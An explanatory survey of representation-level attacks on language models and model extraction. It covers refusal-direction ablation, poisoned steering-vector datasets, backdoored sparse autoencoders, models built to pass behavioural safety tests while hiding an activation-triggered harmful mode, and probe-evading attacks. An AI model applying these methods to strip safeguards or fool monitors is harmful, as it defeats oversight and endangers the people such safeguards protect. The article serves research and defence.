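# Representation-level attacks on language models and their relation to model extraction

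## How a language model turns text into activations and probabilities

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. In doing so, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, usually called activations. In a representation-level attack, an adversary reads or changes those activations directly. Model extraction instead means building a copy of a model, or recovering its parameters, without having the weights, which are the billions of learned numbers that determine what the model computes. The two are related because a copy can match the original's outputs but compute them differently. An attacker who also wants the internal computation has to access the activations or infer something about them from the outputs.

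Nearly all current language models are transformers, a family of neural networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. One short prompt is enough to show the parts needed to understand both representation-level attacks and model extraction.

### From text to hidden states

OpenAI's developer tutorial *Using logprobs* (2023) uses the unfinished sentence "My least favorite TV show is" as an example. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of size v. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into fragments. We will suppose this prompt becomes six tokens, one per word.

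The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector of d numbers, called the token's embedding, where d is the width of the model. Most models also encode the token's position in the sequence. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, keeping its width at d. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state.

The model makes these revisions in blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the standard layout, in which each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. GPT-3 has 96 such blocks.

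Attention moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn each of the six hidden states into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the last position, the one for "is", the model takes the dot product of that position's query with each of the six keys (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the products). It converts the six resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one and uses the weights to average the six value vectors. Another matrix maps this average back to width d, and the model adds the result to the hidden state for "is". Information about "least" and "TV" can reach the last position this way. A layer runs many of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it.

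The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to produce a longer vector, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to width d and adds it to the hidden state.

Both layers add their output to the hidden state rather than replacing it, which is called a residual connection. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream, and point out that information added to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

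Queries, keys, values, the entries of the long feed-forward vector and the hidden states are all activations. The discussion below focuses mostly on hidden states, because all the information a later layer receives about the prompt passes through them. At a width of 4,096, the hidden states for the six-token prompt contain 24,576 numbers at every layer. Researchers call these hidden states the model's representation of the prompt when they treat them as an encoding of the text.

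### From the last hidden state to probabilities

After the final block the model normalizes the vector at each position. One common recipe is the root-mean-square norm, which Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, write as

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(ε + mean of the squared entries of x)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take the vector (1, 7). The mean of its squared entries is 25, so normalization divides by 5 and returns (0.2, 1.4). The vector (10, 70) gives the same answer. Normalization keeps the direction and throws away the overall size: every normalized vector has length √d, apart from the small effect of ε. Many models then multiply each entry by a learned factor and add a learned offset. What comes out is the final hidden state.

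The model predicts the next token from only the final hidden state at the last position, here the one for "is". It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of v raw scores, called logits, one per token. Each logit is the dot product of the token's row with the hidden state, so a token scores high when its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state.

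The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zᵥ))

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The whole model then fits on one line, the form in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, set it out:

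**f(p) = softmax(W g(p))**

Here p is the prompt, f(p) is the list of next-token probabilities, and g(p) is the final hidden state at the last position. The function g stands for everything before the last matrix: embeddings, all the blocks and the final normalization. It is the model's internal transformation. (The literature has several names for W. Carlini and colleagues call it the embedding projection matrix, and others call it the LM head.)

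W has far more rows than columns. Meta's original LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, and GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. W is still a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, W holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total, and g holds the rest.

Interfaces that report probabilities usually give them as natural logarithms, called logprobs. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely tokens. Logarithms are convenient because the logprob of a whole passage is the sum of the logprobs of its tokens.

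OpenAI's tutorial gave GPT-4o mini the example sentence and an instruction to complete it. The most likely next token was "My", with a logprob of −0.479, or a probability of 62%, presumably because the model tended to repeat the sentence from the beginning before finishing it. The next most likely tokens were "one" at 18% and "the" at 5%. The tutorial requested only the top three tokens, so its output doesn't show how the remaining 15% was distributed over the rest of the vocabulary. When the tutorial added "Breaking Bad" to the prompt, the probability of "because" rose to 97%.

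To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, either the most likely one or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities. It then appends the token to the prompt and runs the model again.

### A toy model with four tokens

To illustrate the last step, suppose a model has a vocabulary of v = 4 tokens and a hidden state with d = 2 entries, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). We leave g unspecified, so any pair of numbers can be a hidden state. Suppose a prompt p gives g(p) = (2, 1). Token 3 then has the logit 1×2 + 1×1 = 3, and token 4 has 1×2 − 1×1 = 1. The exponentials of the four logits add up to 32.91, and dividing each exponential by that total gives the token's probability.

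| Token | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.225 | −1.494 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.083 | −2.494 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.610 | −0.494 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.083 | −2.494 |

Each logprob is the logit minus 3.494, the logarithm of 32.91. Subtracting the same number from every logit keeps the differences between tokens, so token 3 is exactly 1 higher than token 1 in both columns. The logits themselves can't be recovered from the probabilities. Logits of (12, 11, 13, 11) would give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Someone who sees all the logprobs therefore knows the logits up to one unknown constant. Finlayson and colleagues handle this by centering the logits, subtracting their average so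 that they sum to zero. Both sets of logits and the logprobs center to (0.25, −0.75, 1.25, −0.75).

The shape of W also limits which probabilities the model can output. If the hidden state is (a, b), the logits are a, b, a + b and a − b, so the logits of tokens 3 and 4 add up to twice the logit of token 1. This means that the probability of token 3 times that of token 4 equals the square of token 1's probability. In the table, 0.610 × 0.083 and 0.225² are both about 0.051. So no hidden state could make this model give tokens 3 and 4 a probability of 45% each and the other two 5% each.

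Full-size models have the same limitation on a larger scale. They compute v logits from only d numbers, so they can't produce most lists of v logits. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes it in terms of rank, the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. However many prompts someone runs through a model, the resulting logit vectors have rank at most d, and the logprob vectors have rank at most d + 1. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the bottleneck partly limits what models can express in practice. As *Lost in Backpropagation* notes, the bottleneck doesn't necessarily affect which token ranks first. It does with the toy W, where token 1's logit is always the average of the logits for tokens 3 and 4, so token 1 can tie for first place but never rank first alone.

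### Who sees what

The company that runs a model can see every quantity described here, and so can anyone who downloads a model with open weights, such as Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B or OpenAI's gpt-oss. The weights are files on the user's machine, so a few lines of code can record a hidden state or overwrite it during a calculation.

Customers of a closed model send prompts over the internet through an interface called an API. It returns text and sometimes a few logprobs, but no hidden states, and customers usually do not know d. OpenAI withheld the architecture and model size from its GPT-4 technical report, and Google withheld the same details for PaLM-2. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the full list of logits.

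OpenAI's API returns logprobs for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page *Create a model response*. The limit in the 2023 tutorial was five. But fewer of OpenAI's leading models now return logprobs at all. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so neither can return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it.

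Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. A developer who posts as J_Kvt later reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply said that this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. Anthropic has a compatibility layer for customers whose software expects OpenAI's interface. Its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists requests for logprobs as "ignored" and the corresponding response field as "always empty".

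An API may not return even the full text a model generates. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's API can return this reasoning in encrypted form for use in later requests, and Anthropic's can return a summary of it.

Providers guard a model's weights because they are the product of all the data, computing and research that went into training. For GPT-4, the computing alone cost a reported $78 million. Another reason, explained by the research organization RAND (2024), is that anyone who has the weights can run the model cheaply with no restrictions or monitoring. A copy of the model gives a rival much of its value without the expense. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges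 with its Claude models to improve their own.

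## What makes an attack representation-level rather than output-only

In an output-only attack, the adversary submits ordinary inputs and sees only what the interface returns, whether text, rankings or probabilities. The accounts that Anthropic accused of copying Claude, for example, could send prompts and read replies but couldn't see or change hidden states. In a representation-level attack, the adversary directly reads or writes activations. The distinction depends on what the adversary can submit, see and alter, not on what they want or what they can infer from what they see.

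### Access and goals

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI separately by the attacker's goals and access. For generative models it lists four goals: disrupting a service, corrupting its results, obtaining private information and getting around restrictions on misuse. It also lists what an attacker might control, including training data, documents that the model will read, the model's parameters, and queries "with or without log probabilities". Activations aren't on this list. The nearest entry, "model control", means changing parameters, so the list has no category for an attacker who intercepts hidden states without changing the weights.

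Attackers can pursue the same goal using a model's outputs or its internal representations. *Just Ask* (2026) describes attackers who recover system prompts, the instructions a company places ahead of the user's text. They do this by chatting with the model, without seeing logits or internal states. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies a server that receives the hidden states for a user's prompt and reconstructs the prompt from them. Both attacks recover private text, but only the second is representation-level, because it uses hidden states. The table sorts the main attacks by access and goal.

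| Access | To change behaviour | To recover private text | To copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out (output-only) | Writing jailbreak prompts, which get around the model's restrictions | Extracting a system prompt by chatting | Distillation: training a student model on the answers |
| Text in, logprobs out (output-only) | Searching for a prompt that makes "Sure" a likely first word | Working back from the probabilities to the prompt | Recovering the unembedding matrix W |
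| Reading activations (representation-level) | Using the readings to choose better prompts | Inverting intercepted hidden states | Training a copy to match hidden states as well as outputs |
| Writing activations (representation-level) | Adding a steering vector | In principle, steering the model to repeat text it would withhold | Submitting chosen hidden states and recording what the later layers return |

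Whether an attack is representation-level does not depend on how much the attacker knows about the model, either. Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the system fully, and black-box if they know little or nothing about it. Fan and Wang's server knows all the weights. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also considers a safety auditor who can read hidden states without knowing the weights. It calls this setting black-box, although the attack is representation-level.

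### Inversion, extraction and steering

Any contiguous part of a model, from a single layer to the whole model, is a function F that maps an input x to an output y. In inversion, the adversary knows F and y and tries to recover x, whereas in extraction they know x and y and try to recover F. Steering changes the computation partway through, so the same x produces a different y.

The toy model with four tokens is small enough to show all three. Let x be the final hidden state (2, 1), and let F be the last step, which turns the hidden state into probabilities. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

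For inversion, suppose the adversary knows W and sees the four logprobs. If the hidden state is (a, b), token 3's logit is higher than token 2's by a and higher than token 1's by b. The logprobs of tokens 3, 2 and 1 are −0.494, −2.494 and −1.494, so the adversary can recover the hidden state with two subtractions, which give a = 2 and b = 1.

Suppose an adversary wants to extract W, which they don't know, and can submit hidden states. Submitting (1, 0) produces the logits 1, 0, 1 and 1, which are the first column of W, and submitting (0, 1) produces the second. If the interface returns logprobs instead of logits, the adversary learns each column up to an added constant.

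To steer the model, the adversary adds the vector (−3, 1) to the hidden state, which becomes (−1, 2). Token 2 then replaces token 3 as the token with the highest logit. The prompt and W are unchanged.

Nobody can solve these problems by hand in a full-size model. Dong and colleagues define inversion as a search for the text whose hidden states, at a given layer, are closest to the ones the adversary observed. This search requires F or a substitute for it. Their auditor, who lacks the weights, runs other texts through the model and trains a second model to translate hidden states back into text.

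In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual form of extraction, in which the attacker collects many prompts with the target's answers and trains a new model to match those answers as closely as possible. This produces a functional copy, which matches the target's outputs but may compute them differently. Parameter recovery aims at the target's weights, and Zhao and colleagues judged it impractical to recover all of them for models with billions of parameters. They also count the theft of prompts and training data as model extraction, but those attacks recover text rather than F.

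Success at one of these problems can help with another. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, point out that someone who has copied a model can use the copy for inversion, because it approximates F. Access to activations also helps with extraction. An attacker who sees the hidden states before and after a layer has that layer's input x and output y, and can try to copy the layer without separating its effect from that of the rest of the model.

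### How much an attacker sees

A hidden state takes far more bits to store than a token. In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, identifying one token takes log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. One hidden state takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, almost 3,900 times as many.

| Observation | Raw size in bits |
|---|---|
| One token of text | 17 |
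| The 20 most likely tokens, with logprobs | about 660 |
| One hidden state | 65,536 |
| Logprobs for the whole vocabulary | 2,048,000 |

These figures overstate what an attacker can learn about the prompt. The full list of logprobs is 31 times the size of the hidden state, but W and the hidden state determine every entry, so the list holds no additional information about the prompt. The hidden states also hold less than their size suggests. For a six-token prompt, they fill 393,216 bits at one layer, but the model computes them from the prompt, so they can't contain more information about it than the prompt's own maximum of 102 bits. They do keep most of those 102 bits, while a single output token reveals at most 17. The extra numbers are more useful to an attacker who wants to copy the model, because each one is a measurement of what F does.

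Experiments also suggest that models use only part of the space in a vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. A vector for Llama-3.1-8B is large enough to hold about 3,860 tokens. The longest passages the model reproduced with at least 99% accuracy had 1,568 tokens for ordinary prose and 792 for random words. The prose passages were longer because the model could predict much of their text without the vector. The vector itself supplied about 4,900 bits, 7% of its raw size. These vectors were optimized to store text, unlike ordinary hidden states.

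*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second network to estimate how much information the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B carried across 262,144 passages. The estimate rose with the number of tokens before the measured position, then levelled off, after more tokens in deep layers than in shallow ones. The paper compares a layer to a communication channel with fixed bandwidth.

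Writing activations gives an attacker much more control than choosing tokens, though less than the difference in raw size suggests. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, added perturbations to the vectors that enter a model's first block and measured how much of the output they could dictate. In Pythia-70M, a small open model of width 512, changing the vector at one position could force about 24 output tokens of Fort's choosing, half the time. When Fort replaced input tokens instead, forcing one output token took about eight replacements. The vector therefore gave about 200 times as much control per position, although its raw size is more than 500 times that of a token. Across the Pythia models, controlling one bit of output took 15 to 25 bits of activation. Fort suspects that the models don't use all 16 bits of each number. The largest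 model tested had only 2.8 billion parameters, and a better search for replacement tokens than the simple one Fort used might narrow the gap.

### Hard cases

In the toy model, the logprobs were enough to recover the final hidden state. An attack that uses them is still output-only, because the adversary submits text and reads what the interface returns. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) treats this kind of access as a scale from text alone, through probabilities for the top few tokens, to probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) tries to estimate the model's width, depth and parameter count, assuming that the attacker sees only the logprob of the token the model picked.

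Companies also sell embeddings. A customer sends a passage and gets back a single vector that summarizes it, usually for a search engine. According to Dong and colleagues, these vectors typically come from averaging an encoder's outputs across the passage. The vector is a representation, so inverting it is a representation-level attack even though the provider sold it as output. However, the customer gets only one vector per passage, from one point in a specialized model, and has no access to the hidden states of the company's chat models.

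Some servers accept vectors in place of tokens. vLLM is a program that runs language models, and its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how to send vectors that the server uses in place of token embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary. A token's embedding is its hidden state before the first block, so the feature gives users write access to activations at the same point where Fort added perturbations. The feature is off by default, and the documentation advises operators to enable it only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the program.

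*Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* (2026) urges companies to accept vectors for their hosted models too. It argues that this creates no fundamentally new attack surface, because attackers would still see only outputs. That argument addresses what attackers can observe but not what they can control, and Fort found that vectors gave them far more control than tokens did.

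NVIDIA promotes vector input in its software as a way to protect confidential prompts. If the vectors are ordinary token embeddings, that protection is weak because a server with the model's embedding table can look up the token for each vector.

AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends vector input when a multimodal encoder or a retrieval system has already produced the vectors. A multimodal encoder turns images or sound into vectors that the language model processes alongside its token embeddings. A retrieval system finds relevant documents, and some pass them to the model as vectors rather than text. Fort cites both as realistic ways for an attacker to control activations. Whoever runs the encoder or the retrieval system can control activations this way, but someone who uploads an image chooses only the pixels, and the encoder computes the vectors. In terms of the attacker's access,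 a malicious image is therefore an ordinary input, although an attacker can adjust pixels much more finely than words. So is malicious text in a document that the system retrieves and pastes into the prompt, an attack NIST calls indirect prompt injection.

An ordinary prompt can also work because of how it changes the hidden states. In *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) describe Doublespeak, an attack in which the prompt's context leads the model to treat a harmless word as a stand-in for a harmful one. They examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 29 requests for which the attack had worked. Early layers represented the word in its usual sense, and later layers in the harmful one. The harmless sense still prevailed at layer 12, where earlier research had found that a single direction in the hidden states best controls refusal. Yona and colleagues suspect that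 the model checks for harm before the harmful meaning has formed.

Doublespeak is described as a representation-level jailbreak. In terms of access, it is output-only, since the attacker only writes text, and it also works on closed models. Every prompt works by changing hidden states, so a definition based on internal effects would include every jailbreak. The label still describes how the attack works, which matters to a developer deciding where to put safety checks.

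### Changing activations and changing weights

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks on a model's inputs from tampering with the model, which it divides into changes to activations and changes to weights. *TamperBench* (2026) uses the terms representation-space and weight-space attacks. Changing activations affects the calculation in progress and leaves the model's files unchanged, while changing weights affects every later calculation until someone restores them.

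*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) uses a different test to separate activation attacks from weight attacks. Under this test, activation attacks modify only the forward pass, the run from input to output, while weight attacks also involve the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. This test is unreliable. Fort needed backward passes to find activation perturbations, and the attack in *Invisible Hands* (2025) changes weights by flipping bits in the memory that stores them, without using the target's gradients, which a backward pass would compute. A simpler test is whether the attacker changes activations or weights.

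Even then, the two kinds of tampering can have identical effects. Suppose an attacker adds the same steering vector to one layer's output for every prompt. Adding that vector once to the layer's bias, a constant the layer adds to its output, would give the same results.

### Who can reach the activations

Customers of a hosted model normally have output-only access, but people on the provider's side can have much more. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) lists insiders at the developer or its cloud company as a threat, because they could read sensitive data or alter the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers compromised servers and injected code, which could tamper with prompts, activations or weights. Dong and colleagues also consider outside auditors. Hidden states help detect factual errors and jailbreaks, so a provider may have good reason to share them.

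People who download an open-weight model have full access to its activations and no need to copy it. The realistic attacks are removing its safeguards or poisoning its weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes the second attack, in which the attacker passes the poisoned weights off as the originals. Researchers can also use open models to study attacks on closed ones. For example, Yona and colleagues used Llama's hidden states to explain why Doublespeak works.

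Split inference exposes activations by design. The user's device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. According to Fan and Wang, this reduces the device's work, keeps the raw text on the device, and lets the model's owner keep most of the weights secret. *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) describes the same arrangement for models that process images as well as text.

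The privacy benefit is doubtful. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working system that keeps two layers on the user's device by default. A simple attacker still recovered about 59% of the tokens, although the test had only 221 samples and results varied by about 10 points between runs. Fan and Wang's server, which had the weights, recovered nearly all tokens.

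Fan and Wang consider only a curious server, but a split model also gives the client write access to the hidden states. A dishonest client could send the server any hidden states it chose and record the replies, as in the toy extraction of W.

When the whole model runs on a phone or another local device, the owner may be able to access both weights and activations. Zhao and colleagues consider parameter recovery a particular concern for such models. A manufacturer can run some layers in a protected area of the processor that the owner can't inspect. But if the other layers run outside that area, hidden states still have to cross the boundary, where the owner can read them.

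## Attacks that change activations

An attacker who can write to a model's hidden states must choose what to write. The simplest method is to subtract the model's activations on one set of texts from its activations on another.

### Steering and ablation

Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer in German. They run a set of German texts and a set of English texts through the model and record one hidden state for each text, at the same layer and usually at the last token. They average each set and subtract:

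s = (mean hidden state for German texts) − (mean hidden state for English texts)

Averaging cancels much of what varies within each set, such as the topic, so s points roughly from English towards German. Steering adds a multiple of s to a hidden state h while the model runs:

h ← h + αs

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever part of h lies along s. It uses the vector ŝ, which is s divided by its own length, and subtracts the projection of h onto it:

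h ← h − (h · ŝ) ŝ

In a model with two-dimensional hidden states, two German texts might give (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two English texts (1, 3) and (3, 1). The German mean is (5, 6) and the English mean is (2, 2), so their difference is s = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is ŝ = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a new English prompt has h = (2, 1). Steering with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), close to the German mean. Ablating h instead uses the projection h · ŝ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Ablating the steered state (5, 5) also gives (0.8, −0.6). The two states differed only along s, so after ablation the later layers receive the same state in both cases.

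Both operations assume that the model represents a trait as a direction (the linear representation hypothesis). For refusal, this assumption holds well enough to make the attacks dangerous. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) ablated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from about 4% to 85%. Thousands of open models with their refusals removed are already available online.

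### Optimized perturbations

A steering vector shifts behaviour in a general way. An attacker who wants exact words can instead search for a perturbation that produces them. Fort searched for perturbations to the vectors that enter a model's first block. After choosing a target text, Fort repeatedly computed how each entry of the perturbation affected the text's probability and adjusted the entries to raise it. In a model whose vectors have 1,024 entries, changing 25 entries of the first token's vector made the model complete a simple sum with "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it output 40 tokens of a poem.

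The length of text that Fort could dictate grew in proportion to the number of positions changed.

| Model | Width | Output tokens controlled per position | Vector entries needed per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |

In Fort's geometric explanation, controlling one bit of output always takes the same number of input bits, so an attacker's control should grow with the model's width. The table fits this only loosely. Pythia-2.8B is wider than Pythia-1.4B but gave the attacker less control, and Phi-1 gave a third as much as a Pythia model of the same width.

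Replacing input tokens is a far weaker attack per position than changing activations, but it is more efficient per bit. In Pythia-70M, controlling one bit of output took about 8 bits of token choice but 22 bits of activation. Fort finds this unsurprising, because the model was trained to respond to tokens and not to arbitrary vectors. Activation attacks are stronger per position because the attacker controls so many more bits at each one.

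Attacks that work on more prompts also give less precise control over the output. In Pythia-1.4B, a perturbation at one position could control about 124 tokens after a single prompt. When the same perturbation had to work on several prompts, each with its own target text, the figure fell to 71 tokens for two prompts, 34 for four and 17 for eight. A steering vector is the extreme case, since it can work on almost any prompt but doesn't determine any particular word.

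### Steering vectors that weaken refusals

Steering can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4% of harmful requests without steering and 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". Adding simple jailbreak prompts raised this to 80%.

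*Steering Externalities* (2026) gives two reasons why steering can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Steering changes the first few tokens of a reply, which often determine whether the model refuses. It can also move the hidden states of harmful requests towards the region typical of harmless ones. The directions for two traits need not be perpendicular, so steering along one can also move activations along the other.

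An attacker can exploit this overlap. People share datasets of paired texts so that others can compute steering vectors from them. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) replaced 4 to 6% of the tokens in such datasets with near-synonyms. Each swap moved the mean slightly towards the direction that suppresses refusals. They tested four advertised traits (Spanish, French, lower case and bold text) on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The poisoned vectors made the models comply with 20 to 55% of harmful requests. With clean vectors at the same strength, compliance stayed below 11% in seven of the eight cases and reached 25% in the other.

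The poisoned vector produced the advertised trait about as often as the clean vector, or more often, so a user who tried it on ordinary prompts would see nothing wrong. Recomputing the vector from the texts wouldn't help, because the texts themselves are poisoned. The attacker needs the target model's weights to choose the words, which limits the attack to open models.

One defence is to ablate the refusal direction from the steering vector itself, subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction before use. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that this closed about 82% of the gap between poisoned and clean vectors without harming ordinary behaviour. The user needs an estimate of the refusal direction from someone other than the person who supplied the dataset.

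Shared sparse autoencoders carry the same risk. These small networks rewrite hidden states as combinations of more interpretable features, and researchers insert them into a model to study or steer it. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered one so that an otherwise unchanged model added a harmless "Hello World" line to the code it wrote.

### The audit gap

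Most safety tests check how a model responds to a set of prompts. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models that pass such tests but comply with harmful requests when someone changes their activations. They trained each of three small open models to keep refusing harmful requests except when one fixed vector was present in the hidden states at a middle layer. The vector was 6% as long as a typical hidden state at that layer.

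On direct harmful requests, the altered models refused at least as reliably as the originals. Jailbreak prompts worked better on one altered model and worse on another, so their success rate was not a consistent sign of alteration. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to tell refusals from compliant answers. It scored the original and altered models almost identically.

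They then searched for a harmful perturbation at the same layer and with the same size limit, without giving the search any information about which direction they had trained. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Starting model | Original under attack | Altered model under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% |

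With random perturbations of the same size, the rate never exceeded 12%, so the direction mattered. Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what passive tests certify and what an intervention can bring out. They also copied hidden states from the altered models into the originals. The originals then complied with 17 to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 0 to 13% when they received their own hidden states back. The altered models' hidden states therefore carried the harmful behaviour even though the models' normal outputs didn't show it.

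This proves that such models can exist, but not that they are common. Jiang and colleagues built theirs deliberately, and when they ran the same audit on four released models with safety training, none showed a large gap. The clearest sign of one was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests when steered and 8 of 60 after a random push. Even the original Qwen 2.5 3B, which nobody had tampered with, complied with nearly half the requests.

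### Which activation changes a prompt can reproduce

Customers of a hosted model normally can't change its activations directly. Whether these attacks should worry the provider depends partly on whether text input can have the same effect.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats an instruction in a prompt as a change to activations, equal to the difference between the hidden states with and without the instruction. But Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same hidden state as steering does.

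The proof relies on there being only countably many prompts but uncountably many possible hidden states. With a vocabulary of four tokens, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 prompts of up to three tokens, so the last token's hidden state at any one layer can take at most 84 values. If those values are points in a plane, a steered state matches a prompt only if it lands exactly on one of them. Real models have vastly more prompts, but still a finite number within any length limit. The proof covers steering vectors made by subtracting means. Even if a vector is designed to match a prompt's hidden state at one position, the match almost surely breaks at the next. Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering isn't, by itself, evidence that a jailbreak prompt exists.

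But an attacker doesn't need an exact match, only similar behaviour, which the theorem doesn't rule out. In the ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for text that, when added to a prompt, brings the hidden states close to those steering would produce.

The added text made four small models answer in German on 87 to 100% of 30 prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded on 87% of prompts, compared with 90% for steering.

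Suppressing refusals was harder. On 22 harmful requests, Gemma-2-2B gave a harmful answer 27% of the time with the added text and 50% of the time with direct steering. With the added text, 91% of the replies contained no stock refusal phrases, so a test that only looked for those phrases would have greatly overstated the attack's success. A single text that Akar optimized on Gemma-2-2B for many harmful requests worked on at most 10% of them in the larger Gemma-2-9B.

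Producing German is an easy case, since anyone can get a model to do it by asking. Refusal matters more for security, but the evidence there is limited to partial success on a few dozen requests. Some of the difficulty comes from having to use real tokens. At a lower steering strength, added text made Gemma-2-2B produce German on 53% of prompts, while freely chosen vectors in place of the added tokens did so on 97%. Replacing each of those vectors with the nearest real token produced no German.

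A model that is vulnerable to steering can still be vulnerable to prompts too. Jiang and colleagues trained a weakness into the hidden states of a Llama model, not into its response to any prompt. An automated search for jailbreak text still succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful requests with the altered model, compared with 16% with the original.

### Probes and decoys

A probe can check for a harmful request before the model writes anything. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier for each layer on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, then combined several layers into one detector. It separated harmful from benign prompts with up to 99% accuracy. Even when a jailbreak had stopped the model from refusing, the hidden states often still showed that the request was harmful.

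Accuracy was only about 84% on one mixed dataset of tweets and other harmful text. The training data may partly explain this, because the harmful examples described explicit images and the benign ones described scenes in a home. An attacker who knew the detector's details defeated a single-layer version every time and the multi-layer version in up to 58% of attempts. Liu and colleagues attribute the multi-layer version's greater resistance to conflicts between layers, where a change that avoids detection at one layer makes detection at another more likely.

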